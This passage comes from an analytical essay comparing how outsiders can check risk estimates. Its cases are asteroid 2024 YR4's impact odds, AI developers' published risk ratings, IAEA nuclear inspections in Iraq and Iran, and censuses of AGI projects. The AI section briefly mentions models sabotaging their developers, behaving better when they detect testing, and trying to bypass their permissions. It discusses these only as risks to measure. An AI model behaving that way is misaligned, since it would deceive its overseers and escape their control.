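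Webb observed YR4 again on 18 and 26 February 2026. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the faintest detection of a near-Earth object so far. Three subgroups of the team measured the asteroid's position separately, using different methods, and their results agreed closely. The new orbit has YR4 passing 22,900 ± 800 km from the Moon's centre, so the chance of a lunar impact is now zero. NASA (2026) gives the distance from the surface as 21,200 km.

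The published numbers are detailed enough for a reader to redo the estimate. De Wit and colleagues give the asteroid's predicted position in 2032 as a distance along a line:

- Before the 2026 images, the position was −269,000 ± 23,000 km.
- A lunar impact required a position between −260,500 and −257,870 km.
- After the images, the position was −280,610 ± 720 km.

If the errors follow a normal distribution, the earlier prediction gives about a 4.2% chance that the asteroid's position falls in the stretch that leads to an impact, close to NASA's 4.3%. The new position is about 20,000 km from that stretch, or 28 times the new uncertainty. It differs from the earlier prediction by only half the earlier uncertainty, so it is consistent with the earlier error estimate.

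### Forces other than gravity

An orbit calculation that leaves out a force could give a wrong answer with too small a margin of error. Gravity accounts for nearly all of an asteroid's motion, but sunlight also has a slight effect. The surface warms in the sun and gives off the heat later, after the asteroid has turned. The escaping heat pushes the asteroid weakly in the opposite direction. Over many years this push, called the Yarkovsky effect, can noticeably speed an asteroid up or slow it down along its orbit.

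Calculating the push from first principles requires the asteroid's size, spin and ability to hold heat, which astronomers rarely know. Instead, they usually add a small acceleration along the orbit to the equations of motion, set by a single number called A2. If the observations cover enough years, they fit A2 together with the rest of the orbit. If not, they try a range of plausible values and see how much these increase the uncertainty of the prediction.

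De Wit and colleagues found no sign of the effect in their data, so they let A2 vary by 5 × 10^−13 astronomical units per day squared in either direction for an asteroid 60 m across. That is about 10^−11 metres per second squared, or a trillionth of the gravity at the Earth's surface. It increased the uncertainty for 2032 by 5%, far too little to put the Moon back within the range of possible paths. The direct pressure of sunlight mattered even less.

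The effect may matter more for later passes. Farnocchia (2026), in *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4*, reports that the asteroid rotates once every 19.5 minutes and that heat takes weeks to months to escape from its deeper layers. The strongest push should therefore come from seasonal heating along its orbit, and astronomers may be able to measure that push at a future encounter. However, the 2026 observations rule out an impact on the Earth or the Moon for at least a century.

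### The Torino and Palermo scales

Astronomers grade possible impacts on two scales. The Torino scale is for the public and runs from 0 to 10, based on the probability of an impact and the damage it would do. Most listed asteroids are at 0, and a routine discovery that deserves a little attention is at 1. Level 3 means at least a 1% chance of an impact that could cause local destruction, and level 4 means the same chance of one that could cause regional devastation. Levels 8 to 10 are for collisions that are certain to happen. YR4 went from 0 to 1 on 29 December 2024 and to 3 on 27 January 2025, the highest level since Apophis, then back to 0 in February. According to NASA's description of level 3, new observations will most likely return the asteroid to 0.

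In *Quantifying the Risk Posed by Potential Earth Impacts*, Chesley, Chodas and colleagues (2002) consider this scale useful for the public but too coarse for specialists. It ignores the time until impact, so an impact in 90 days gets the same level as one in 90 years. It also puts nearly identical cases on different levels. YR4, for example, moved up two levels when its impact probability crossed 1%, although the estimate had been climbing steadily for weeks.

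They proposed what became the Palermo scale, which compares the probability of the predicted impact with the chance that any asteroid of at least that energy will hit the Earth before the same date. The formula, as *The Palermo Technical Impact Hazard Scale* gives it, is

PS = log10 [ P / (f × T) ], with f = 0.03 × E^(−4/5)

where P is the impact probability, T is the number of years until the date, E is the energy in megatons of TNT, and f is the yearly background frequency of impacts with at least that energy. A score of 0 means that the predicted impact is as likely as a random one, and −2 means that it is 1% as likely.

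For YR4 at its peak, P was 0.031 and T was 7.8 years. Assume an energy of 10 megatons, slightly less than the 2002 paper's formulas give for an ordinary stony asteroid 60 m across on this orbit. Then:

f = 0.03 × 10^(−0.8) = 0.0048 a year, or one impact in about 210 years

PS = log10 [ 0.031 / (0.0048 × 7.8) ] = log10 (0.83) = −0.08

The predicted impact was therefore almost as likely as a random impact of the same energy. Five days later, P was 0.00004 and the score was about −3.

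The formula's background frequency looks much too high for an asteroid this small. Farnocchia's presentation gives an average of about 5,000 years between impacts of this size. With that figure, the peak score would be about +1.3, meaning the predicted impact was 20 times as likely as a random one. The choice of background rate therefore affects the score far more than the difference between NASA's peak probability of 3.1% and the 2.8% in ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025).

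### How outsiders check an estimate

The first safeguard is public observations. Observatories around the world send their measurements to the Minor Planet Center, a clearing house in Massachusetts, which publishes them so that anyone with the right software can fit an orbit. Having many observers also protects against a fault at one telescope, such as a clock that is a second slow.

The three centres calculate separately, and their results can differ even with identical data. An orbit fit gives more weight to precise measurements, and analysts have to decide how precise each one is and which to discard. The few measurements of YR4 from around its discovery had a large influence because the asteroid was closest then. The Catalina team remeasured its early images to get better error estimates. One image from 25 December showed only a faint streak, with an uncertainty at least eight times that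 of the discovery images, but it was useful because it was the earliest.

The three centres met on 22 and 23 January 2025, compared results and looked for the causes of their differences. They accepted small disagreements but agreed that all three should cross 1% at the same time, which they did on 27 January. This spared the public a confusing dispute about whether the threshold had been reached, but it also made their agreement that day weaker evidence than three fully independent calculations would have been.

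Groups outside the three centres have also checked the work, which they could do only because the measurements are public. Vavilov, Liu and Hestroffer (2025), in *Reweighting the Observations*, proposed a different way to weight the measurements of YR4. *A practical re-weighting scheme of data fitting* (2026) applies such a scheme to the observations available on several dates in January and February 2025 and calculates an impact probability for each date.

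Others looked for the asteroid in old images. If YR4 were on course to hit the Earth in 2032, it would have been in a particular part of the sky when it passed in 2016 and 2020. The B612 Foundation's *Asteroid Institute Analyzes 2024 YR4 Impact Risk* describes a search for it at these positions. A clear image with nothing at the right spot would rule out the impact, unless the asteroid was too faint to see or had blurred into a streak. Farnocchia therefore recommends using such negative results only as a last resort and after peer review. *2024 YR4: Identification of Possible Precoveries in 2016 IPTF Data* (2026) reports possible sightings from 2016.

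The record of past listings is hard to use for checking whether published impact probabilities are accurate. Apophis and YR4 both reached about 3%, and 2025 FA22 reached Torino level 1 with a probability of 0.012%, before further observations ruled out all three impacts. We would expect these outcomes if the estimates were right, but also if they were ten times too high. About one in 33 asteroids that reach 3% should hit, but only two have reached that level in about twenty years, so it would take centuries to collect 33 cases. Chesley and colleagues warned in 2002 that impact probabilities could be wrong by a factor of ten or more, though usually by much less, mainly because the size of the measurement errors is uncertain.

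Outsiders can test the orbits without waiting for an impact. They can compare each new observation with the position predicted from the earlier orbit, and check whether the error is as large as the astronomers expected. In February 2026, the error in YR4's predicted position was half the stated uncertainty. Astronomers constantly make these comparisons for many asteroids, so a systematic fault in their error estimates should show up.

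### The risk ratings that AI developers publish

AI developers also publish estimates of rare and serious harm. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, does so in risk reports and in system cards, which describe how it tested a new model. Its risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 covers "sabotage risk", the risk that a model's own actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The system card for Claude Opus 4.8 summarises catastrophic risks more broadly (Anthropic, 2026). *System Card: Claude Sonnet 5* (Anthropic, 2026) and *System Card: Claude Opus 5* (Anthropic, 2026) rate "alignment risk", the risk of harm from a model that acts against its developer's intentions.

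| Model | Published in 2026 | Kind of risk | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Risk report | Sabotage | "very low but not negligible" |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | System card, May | Catastrophic risks from deployment | "low" |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | System card, June | Alignment | "very low", though higher than for earlier Sonnet models |
| Claude Opus 5 | System card, July | Alignment | "very low", but higher than for models before Claude Mythos Preview |

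These ratings are much harder to compare than impact probabilities. The "low" for Opus 4.8 and the "very low" for Opus 5 cover different risks, so they don't show that Opus 4.8 was riskier. The words also have no obvious numerical meaning. One reader might take "very low" to mean one in a thousand and another one in a million, and both could agree with the rating. The Torino scale uses words too, but its level 3 begins at a stated probability.

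Anthropic based its rating for Opus 5 partly on an earlier one. It had judged the alignment risk of Claude Fable 5 to be very low, and it found that Opus 5 was no more capable overall and had no new worrying traits. Reusing the earlier judgement is a sensible way to save effort, but if that judgement was too optimistic, the one about Opus 5 probably is too.

Outsiders can run their own tests on a released model and see whether the results match the system card, but they can't inspect the records of its training or of its use inside the company unless the developer lets them. Their test results may also be misleading if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves better than usual.

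Anthropic (2025) invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to independently review its pilot report on the sabotage risk of Claude Opus 4. It published METR's review alongside the report, with some passages of the publication blacked out, and described this as a trial of a possible future accountability process. The asteroid system is more open, because a group in Paris can check NASA's figure without being invited.

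Commentators can also examine the argument in a system card. In *Claude Opus 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected to how Anthropic interpreted some experiments that the model had failed, partly by sitting idle for hours. He argued that a competent user would have noticed and corrected the idling, so the failures provide little evidence about what the model can do with good supervision. Reviewers can find weak reasoning this way, but they depend on what the developer chose to include.

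The record of past ratings is the least useful check so far. If no catastrophe follows a rating of "very low", the true risk could still have been one in twenty. More ratings alone won't solve this, but developers could also forecast smaller events that happen often enough to count. For example, a company could predict that a model will try to bypass its permissions 10 to 30 times in the next three months of internal use, then publish the actual number. If the number repeatedly fell outside the predicted range, readers would have good reason to doubt the overall rating too.

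## Nuclear declarations in Iraq and Iran

Governments can deliberately hide nuclear work, a problem that asteroid surveys don't face. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), nearly every state without nuclear weapons has agreed to declare its nuclear material and facilities to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an inspectorate in Vienna linked to the United Nations. These declarations form a register, which the agency has spent decades checking. In 2025 it carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in 191 states, checked more than 24,000 seals and maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

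### Correct and complete declarations

A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if nothing is missing from it. Suppose a state declares 100 kg of uranium in one store. If the store holds only 90 kg, the declaration is incorrect. If it holds 100 kg but the state has another 50 kg elsewhere, the declaration is correct but incomplete. The IAEA tries to verify both. Checking correctness gives assurance that a state hasn't diverted its declared material to weapons, and checking completeness gives assurance that it has no undeclared material.

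Inspectors test correctness by material accounting, which resembles a shop's stocktaking. For each facility they calculate:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 1,000 kg of nuclear material, receives 500 kg and ships 450 kg, so it should have 1,050 kg left. If inspectors measure 1,040 kg, then 10 kg is unaccounted for. That may mean theft, or only that scales and samples are imprecise. If the combined measurement error has a standard deviation of 6 kg, a plant with no theft will show a shortfall of 10 kg or more about 5% of the time. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has opened a container or moved it.

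Inspectors rarely measure everything, but they can calculate how likely a sample is to reveal missing material. If an operator has emptied ten of the 500 drums in a store, an inspector who opens 50 at random has about a 65% chance of finding at least one empty drum. Opening 100 raises the chance to about 90%.

The calculation works because she has a list of drums to sample from. If the state keeps ten more drums in a warehouse it never declared, she won't find them even if she opens all 500 on the list. Material accounting alone therefore can't show that a declaration is complete. A state with a separate secret supply of uranium, and separate plants to process it, could keep perfect accounts for everything it had declared.

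Accounting can sometimes prove that a declaration is incomplete. In 1992 North Korea told the agency that it had separated a small amount of plutonium in a single campaign. The agency's analysis of samples indicated several campaigns, so there was probably more plutonium than North Korea had declared. The agency could detect this only because the hidden activity had left traces in the declared material.

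### Iraq before and after 1991

Iraq's declared nuclear work took place mainly at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad with a Soviet and a French research reactor. Inspectors visited about twice a year. They checked the reactor fuel, some of which was highly enriched uranium, and found that it matched Iraq's records.

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share, typically to 3–5% for power stations and about 90% for weapons. Iraq had declared no enrichment plant.

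After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it to reveal its entire programme and gave inspectors far wider access than before. In June 1991 they photographed lorries carrying away parts of large electromagnetic machines for enriching uranium. In July Iraq admitted that it had been working on several enrichment methods. It had begun operating a plant at Tarmiya, was building a second like it, and had a centre for designing weapons at Al Atheer. Some of the secret work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings the inspectors didn't routinely visit. Iraqi scientists had also separated a few grams of plutonium from uranium they had secretly irradiated in one of the inspected reactors.

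In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) write that the safeguards system had "largely missed" this programme, and they point to undeclared sites and purchases from abroad as the main loopholes. The twice-yearly checks had tested Iraq's fuel accounts reasonably well, but those accounts covered only a small part of Iraq's nuclear work.

In 1995 Iraq admitted that after invading Kuwait in August 1990 it had started a crash project to make a bomb from the highly enriched fuel it had declared. It hoped to finish before the agency could react. Bombing in January 1991 interrupted the work. A correct declaration describes the material only on the day of the inspection, and with six months between visits Iraq would have had time to use it.

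### The Additional Protocol

The agency's legal authority was already broader than its practice. Its governing Board concluded in the early 1990s that the standard 1972 safeguards agreement had always entitled the agency to check that states' declarations were complete as well as correct. The US Department of Energy (2021) dates a formal reaffirmation of this to 1995. But the right to look for undeclared material was of limited use because inspectors had little information about where to look and few rights to enter places other than declared sites.

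The agency's reform plan, Programme 93+2, therefore had two parts. It could introduce some measures under existing agreements, but others needed a new legal instrument. These became the Model Additional Protocol, which the Board approved in May 1997, as the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* recounts. It is a model because each state concludes its own version, and a state can refuse to. It adds three main powers:

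- The state must declare more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines, centrifuge manufacturing, exports of specialised equipment and some research that uses no nuclear material.
- Inspectors can visit places beyond the declared facilities, usually at a day's notice. The agency calls this complementary access.
- They can take environmental samples there, such as dust from a wall. A few microscopic particles may show that someone has handled enriched uranium in the building.

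The wider declarations let the agency check one part of a nuclear programme against another. For example, if a state has made parts for 5,000 centrifuges but has only 3,000 in its declared plants, inspectors can ask where the rest are. A state that wants to hide a plant must also hide the plant's suppliers or falsify their records, which gives inspectors more chances to find an inconsistency.

### What the broader conclusion claims

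For a state with both agreements in force, the agency may draw what it calls the broader conclusion, that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". According to Hiroshima for Peace, the agency bases this conclusion on finding no indication that the state diverted declared material and no indication of undeclared material or activities.

The value of a "no indication" finding depends on how good the search was. The agency doesn't attach a probability to the finding or estimate how much material it might have missed. The finding also covers only the period under review, so a state with a large civilian programme can receive it one year and begin a secret programme the next.

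In 2024 the agency applied safeguards in 190 states, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Of these, 182 had comprehensive agreements, which require them to declare all their nuclear material, and 137 of the 182 also had additional protocols. The agency drew the broader conclusion for only 75 states. For 61 others with both agreements, it concluded only that declared material had remained in peaceful use. Those 61 states aren't necessarily under suspicion, since the agency may still be evaluating whether they have undeclared material or activities. In all, the agency had not reached a conclusion on completeness for 107 of the 182 states, more than half.

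Once the agency has drawn the conclusion, it can reduce inspections of less sensitive parts of a state's nuclear industry. This is a sensible use of a limited budget, but it makes a mistaken conclusion more harmful, because inspectors would spend less time where they might notice the mistake.

### How Natanz and Fordow became known

Iran has had a comprehensive safeguards agreement since 1974. It signed an additional protocol in December 2003 but never brought it into force. It applied the protocol voluntarily until February 2006 and again from January 2016 to February 2021. Both enrichment plants at the centre of its programme became public through sources other than routine inspections.

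| Site | When and how it became public | How far construction had gone |
|---|---|---|
| Natanz | August 2002, from an exiled Iranian opposition group | By February 2003, more than 100 of about 1,000 planned centrifuges stood in a pilot plant; underground halls for over 50,000 more were under construction |
| Fordow | September 2009, from the American, British and French governments, days after Iran had told the agency | Advanced: pipes, cables and mountings were in place for about 3,000 centrifuges, but no centrifuges |

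The exiles described Natanz as a plant for making nuclear fuel, and outside analysts later identified it from satellite images as an enrichment site. Western intelligence services may have known of it before the exiles spoke. They had been watching Fordow, which is inside a mountain near Qom, and many observers believe Iran declared that site because it had learned of the surveillance. The agency first visited each site after its disclosure.

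Iran argued that its long silence about Natanz had not broken the rules. Under the original rule, a state normally had to submit design information at least 180 days before a new facility was due to receive nuclear material. A declaration could therefore be complete without listing a half-built plant that held no uranium. The agency had already offered states a stricter version, modified Code 3.1, which requires them to report a new facility as soon as they decide to build it. Iran accepted the stricter rule in 2003 but announced in 2007 that it was returning to the old one, which the agency said it couldn't do on its own. Under the stricter rule, Iran should have declared Fordow years earlier than it did.

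Iran had also left out smaller sites. In June 2025 the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, reported that inspectors had found man-made uranium particles at Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad (UN News, 2025). The agency concluded that the three sites were part of a structured nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s. It could not determine whether the material that left the particles was still outside safeguards. The same investigation found no evidence of a current secret weapons programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*. Environmental sampling let the agency detect an omission about twenty years later, but the agency couldn't tell from the particles how much uranium had been there or where it had gone.

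### Losing track of the uranium

Israel attacked several Iranian nuclear sites between 13 and 24 June 2025, and the United States struck three on 22 June. The agency had been inspecting Iranian facilities almost daily until the attacks began, and it withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month.

The agency's best estimate of Iran's enriched uranium therefore dates from the day the attacks started. These figures come from the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, a report to its Board dated 4 June 2026.

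| Material | Stock on 13 June 2025 |
|---|---|
| Uranium hexafluoride, enriched up to 2% | 2,391.1 kg |
| Uranium hexafluoride, up to 5% | 6,024.4 kg |
| Uranium hexafluoride, up to 20% | 184.1 kg |
| Uranium hexafluoride, up to 60% | 440.9 kg |
| Other chemical forms | 834.4 kg |
| Total | 9,874.9 kg |

The 60% material worries governments most because it needs little further enrichment to become weapons-grade. The 440.9 kg stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, which would be enough for ten bombs at the agency's planning figure of 25 kg each. Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* reports that Grossi also gave ten as the maximum and added that this doesn't mean Iran has a weapon. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the stock. The other 8 kg is an estimate based on information from Iran and the plants' past operating records.

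The agency says it has lost "continuity of knowledge" over this material. The term refers to the unbroken series of seals, camera recordings and inspections that lets inspectors rely on earlier measurements. Once there is a gap, they have to find the material and measure it again.

Iran let inspectors into some undamaged facilities in late 2025, under an agreement that it terminated that November. The agency stopped its work again after further American and Israeli attacks began on 28 February 2026. Between then and June, it visited only one of Iran's 22 declared facilities, the Bushehr nuclear power station. The agency could not say how much enriched uranium Iran had, what form it was in or where it was.

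The agency has learned very little from commercial satellite images. In February 2026 it reported regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. Images also showed activity at Natanz and Fordow, but without access the agency couldn't confirm its purpose, according to WDEF's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* (2026) reports that Grossi said in June there was a "widespread impression" that the stock was still at Isfahan. That may well be right, but the material would fit in a few vehicles, so an impression is a poor substitute for measuring it.

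The agency's latest report, from 13 November 2026, goes further than the June one. In it, Grossi writes that the agency "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material. This is weaker than a finding that Iran has diverted some, but it means the agency can no longer confirm even that the declaration is correct. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026) gives the missing quantities as 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium and 8,599.6 kg of lower-enriched material. The second figure is the sum of the three lower grades of hexafluoride in the table above, and both figures are seventeen months out of date.

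The agency lost track of Iran's equipment even earlier. Its inspectors have had no access since February 2021 to the workshops that make, assemble and test centrifuges, so it doesn't know how many Iran has. Not knowing the number is more serious when inspectors also can't locate the uranium the centrifuges might enrich.

A new enrichment plant at Isfahan adds a third uncertainty. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due there the next day, when the bombing began. As of November 2026, the IAEA doesn't know the plant's exact location, its condition or whether it contains nuclear material, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The plant's entry makes the register more complete but doesn't give inspectors the exact location they need to visit it.

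Iran says it can't return to normal inspections under the threat of attack. Its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, argued on 29 November that the IAEA can't demand inspections while refusing to condemn strikes on the sites (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026). The agency maintains that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. In September its Board referred Iran to the UN Security Council, and on 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

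Iran's complaint, whatever its legal merits, reflects a real weakness of registers. An accurate list of sites helps both inspectors and anyone planning to bomb the sites. If states expect declarations to expose them to attack, they have a reason to declare less.

### Why known cases don't give a detection rate

The number of secret nuclear programmes that have come to light does not show how good the world is at finding them. Iraq's programme became known in full because Iraq lost a war. Exiles revealed Natanz, and intelligence services revealed Fordow. A secret programme in a country that fought no war and attracted no spies or informants would be missing from the count, and there could be none of these or several.

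Allison and Herzog judge that the agency, with help from national intelligence services, kept the odds of undetected proliferation low for much of the period since the Cold War. This seems plausible, since producing bomb material usually takes large, visible plants, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. But they don't base this judgment on a measured detection rate. Their model of hiding and detection uses the difference between two scores, P for the ability to evade detection and D for the ability to detect. They start P at 20 and D at 50 because experts broadly agree that detectors are ahead. They call these scores abstract indices and offer the model as a way to structure the analysis, not as a prediction. The model can show what happens if evasion improves faster than detection, but not how many programmes are hidden now.

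Programmes that states reveal themselves offer only a limited test of how often the agency detects secret work. Libya gave up a secret weapons programme in December 2003, under pressure from Western governments that already knew about parts of it. The agency had exposed neither Libya's programme nor Iraq's, although both states had comprehensive safeguards agreements. If the agency's chance of detecting such a programme was p, its chance of missing both was (1 − p)², which is 25% if p is 50% and 4% if p is 80%. The two misses are therefore some evidence against a very high detection rate, but they are consistent with almost any lower rate.

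Even that overstates what we can learn from the two cases. A sample of programmes revealed late consists mostly of ones that inspectors missed. If inspectors had exposed Libya's programme in 2000, for example, it would not be in the sample. Neither country had an additional protocol in force at the time, so we can infer little from these cases about inspections under today's stronger powers.

Planted test cases, like those for the analyst who searches electricity records, would avoid the bias towards misses. But a team that hides something for a month on a limited budget may be much easier to find than a state that has had ten years to prepare.

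### Chips, weights and researchers

Nuclear safeguards concentrate on enriched uranium and plutonium because these are the hardest parts of a bomb to obtain and among the easiest to detect. The weapon can be assembled in a small laboratory, where outsiders are unlikely to notice it. Inspectors of AI development would also need something scarce and countable to track. AI projects depend on chips, researchers and weights, the adjustable numbers that make up a trained model. Each differs from uranium in a way that affects how inspectors could account for it.

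| | What inspectors could count | Sign that some has gone | What a recount shows after a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium | Weight and enrichment | The stock is short | Whether the declared amount is still there |
| AI chips | Individual chips, by serial number | Chips are missing | Whether the chips are there, but not what they computed |
| Model weights | Copies on declared servers | None, if someone has made a copy | Nothing about copies elsewhere |
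| Researchers | Names on a staff list | Someone has left | Who works there, but not what they do elsewhere |

Chips are the closest match to uranium in AI development. They are physical objects, and few companies can make advanced ones, so sales records can supply a starting inventory. But enriching uranium changes its composition, which leaves some evidence of what people have done to it, while a chip looks the same whether it has trained a dangerous model or served a shopping website.

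A break in monitoring would therefore do different damage in the nuclear and AI cases. If inspectors returned to Isfahan and found all 440.9 kg, they would have recovered most of what they lost in June 2025. Suppose instead that they lost access for six months to a data centre with 10,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. Each can perform about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of that speed, the site could perform about 6 × 10^25 operations during the gap, six times the European Union's threshold for a single model. The inspectors might return to find every chip in its rack and still not know whether anyone had trained a model. Logs that the operator can't alter would help, much as seals and cameras do, if they kept recording while the inspectors were away.

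Accounting fails almost completely for weights. The material balance works because removing uranium leaves less behind, whereas a thief can copy a model and leave the original untouched. Inspectors can also lose track of a model even if they track the chips that trained it perfectly, because the chips do not become part of the model the way uranium becomes part of a bomb. Once training ends, the developer can move the weights to a different and often much smaller set of chips.

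It is easy to count researchers but hard to keep track of them, because they take their knowledge with them when they change jobs. Tracking their movements would also intrude on their lives in a way that sealing a drum of uranium does not. For much the same reasons, nuclear safeguards don't keep accounts of physicists. Inspectors might still use an unusual cluster of hires to decide where to look.

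Undeclared chips would also be weaker evidence than undeclared uranium. Man-made uranium particles at a site with no declared nuclear work are suspicious because few innocent activities produce them. Companies worldwide use AI chips for ordinary purposes, so an inspector who found an unlisted cluster would still have to learn what it was for. This makes false alarms more likely in any search for hidden AI facilities.

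The rule on when to declare transfers more easily to AI. The old 180-day rule let a state build most of an enrichment plant before telling anyone. The AI register proposed by McKernon and colleagues would similarly let a developer finish a model first, because it would require a filing only before public release. An AI counterpart to modified Code 3.1 would require notice when a company decides to build a large data centre or plans a large training run. As McKernon and colleagues warn about early filings, many of those plans would change or fail, so the register would need frequent corrections. But an undeclared building site would already be a violation, and inspectors could act before the project had trained anything.

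## Two surveys of artificial general intelligence projects, 2017 and 2020

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can reason across a wide range of subjects, as people can, rather than only within one task such as chess. In the 2010s no law required organisations trying to build it to declare themselves, so anyone counting them had to search for them. The first such census, *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017), found 45 active projects. Baum directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which studies threats to civilisation. Three years later, *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72.

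The second survey also counted the projects of 2017 again, with three more years of evidence and better search methods. The two counts can be compared to check how many projects the first survey missed.

### What counted as a project

Baum worked entirely from public information. According to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, he went through eleven earlier surveys of artificial general intelligence, eight years of the field's journal, seven years of conference proceedings and two online lists. He also searched Google and Google Scholar, and used what he already knew. The 2020 team started from his list and checked newer issues of the journal and proceedings. It also searched Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and used suggestions from readers of the first survey.

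A project qualified if it was working towards AGI, human-level AI or superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability, even if it didn't use the term AGI. It also had to show some sign of activity within a three-year period, such as a paper, a blog post or a change to its website, though not necessarily any technical progress. A project that closed in 2019 therefore still counts as active in 2020. The total of 72 covers 2018 to 2020, so fewer projects were probably running at any one time.

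The 2020 survey excluded 39 projects that used the label "AGI" but showed little or no relevant work, including a checkers program on GitHub and several Crunchbase companies whose websites no longer worked.

The rule for deep learning, the training of large neural networks, was stricter. To be included, a group that worked only on deep learning had to say explicitly that it was trying to build AGI. Fitzgerald and colleagues explain that there were too many deep-learning projects to examine one by one, and that these would have far outnumbered the other projects on the list.

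For each project the team recorded seven attributes: type of institution, country, size, stated goals, attention to safety, military connections and whether the code was public. Of the 72 projects, 39 were at least partly in private companies, 32 were based in the United States and five in China. Nine had military connections, mostly funding for basic research. The team could rule out such connections for only two projects, and whether the other 61 had any is unknown.

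### New, missed and ended projects

| | Projects | Active in 2017 | Active in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the 2017 list and still going | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| On the 2017 list but ended | 12 | 12 | – |
| Missed in 2017 and still going | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Missed in 2017 and ended | 1 | 1 | – |
| Started after 2017 | 15 | – | 15 |
| Total | 85 | 70 | 72 |

By the corrected figures, the field hardly grew in three years, from 70 projects to 72, although the published totals rose by 60%, from 45 to 72. Most of the apparent growth came from the new sources. Crunchbase supplied 14 of the 39 new names, GitHub 11 and a reader one. With only the 2017 methods, the team would have found 46 projects in 2020, one more than Baum had.

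The change of method also affected how corporate the field appears. When the team applied its 2020 coding rules to Baum's list, 11 projects were in private companies. The recount of 2017 had 32, and the 2020 list has 39. So three quarters of the increase in company projects came from finding companies that Baum had missed, and a quarter from real change. Of the 29 private companies new to the 2020 list, 14 came from Crunchbase, five from GitHub and ten from other sources.

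Projects ended in various ways. Microsoft bought Maluuba, a company in Montreal, and absorbed it. SNePS, a project at the State University of New York at Buffalo, stopped when its leaders retired. The leader of a Swedish project called Alice in Wonderland moved to Animats, another project on the list. For most of the rest, the only evidence that they ended is that public updates stopped, which would also happen if a project continued in private.

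Some projects changed their names or their aims. The 2017 survey lists OpenCog as CogPrime, a name that has since fallen out of use. Baidu Research, part of the Chinese search company, said in 2018 that it was working on AGI. By 2020 AGI no longer seemed to be a significant theme of its work, but the 2018 claim was recent enough to keep it on the 2020 list.

### How complete the 2017 list was

Baum's list had 45 of the 70 projects now known to have been active in 2017, so it was at most 64% complete. The 70 include only projects that somebody has found. If 90 were active, the list was 50% complete. Fitzgerald and colleagues say their own total of 72 is also a lower bound on the number of projects.

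The true 2017 total was probably higher than 70. By 2020, 12 of the 45 projects that Baum listed (27%) had ended, compared with only one of the 25 he missed. Some of this difference may be real, because many of the missed projects were young companies, while academic projects often end when a professor retires or changes jobs. But a search in 2020 is also more likely to find a project that still exists than one that has ended. If the missed projects ended at the same rate as the listed ones, Baum missed about 33 projects, of which 24 survived to 2020. The total for 2017 would then be about 78, and Baum's list would have been 58% complete.

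Fitzgerald and colleagues are less worried about this. They argue that Crunchbase and GitHub profiles usually stay online after a project ends, so a search of those sites in 2017 would probably also have led to a total of about 70. They may be right about the profiles, but an abandoned profile gives a researcher less evidence that real work took place, and the team excluded projects that lacked such evidence.

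Six of the missed projects had no public presence in 2017, so no search of public sources could have found them. Baum found 45 of the other 64 projects, or 70%. The team later discovered the six by comparing the founding dates that projects gave with the dates their websites first appeared in the Internet Archive. The team suggests that about six projects may also have had no public presence in 2020.

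That estimate looks low, because it is based only on projects that had become visible by 2020. Mind Simulation, a Russian laboratory, dates its founding to 2014 but launched its website in 2020. A project that started in 2017 and took as long to launch a website would not have appeared until 2023, and one that never went public would not appear in any edition.

The omissions were very uneven by size. The figures below compare Baum's list with the recount of 2017, using the team's size classes.

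| Size | Approximate full-time staff | Active in 2017 | On Baum's list | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | up to 5 | 28 | 13 | 46% |
| Small to medium | 5–15 | 21 | 12 | 57% |
| Medium | 15–30 | 15 | 14 | 93% |
| Medium to large | 30–50 | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| Large | 50 or more | 4 | 4 | 100% |

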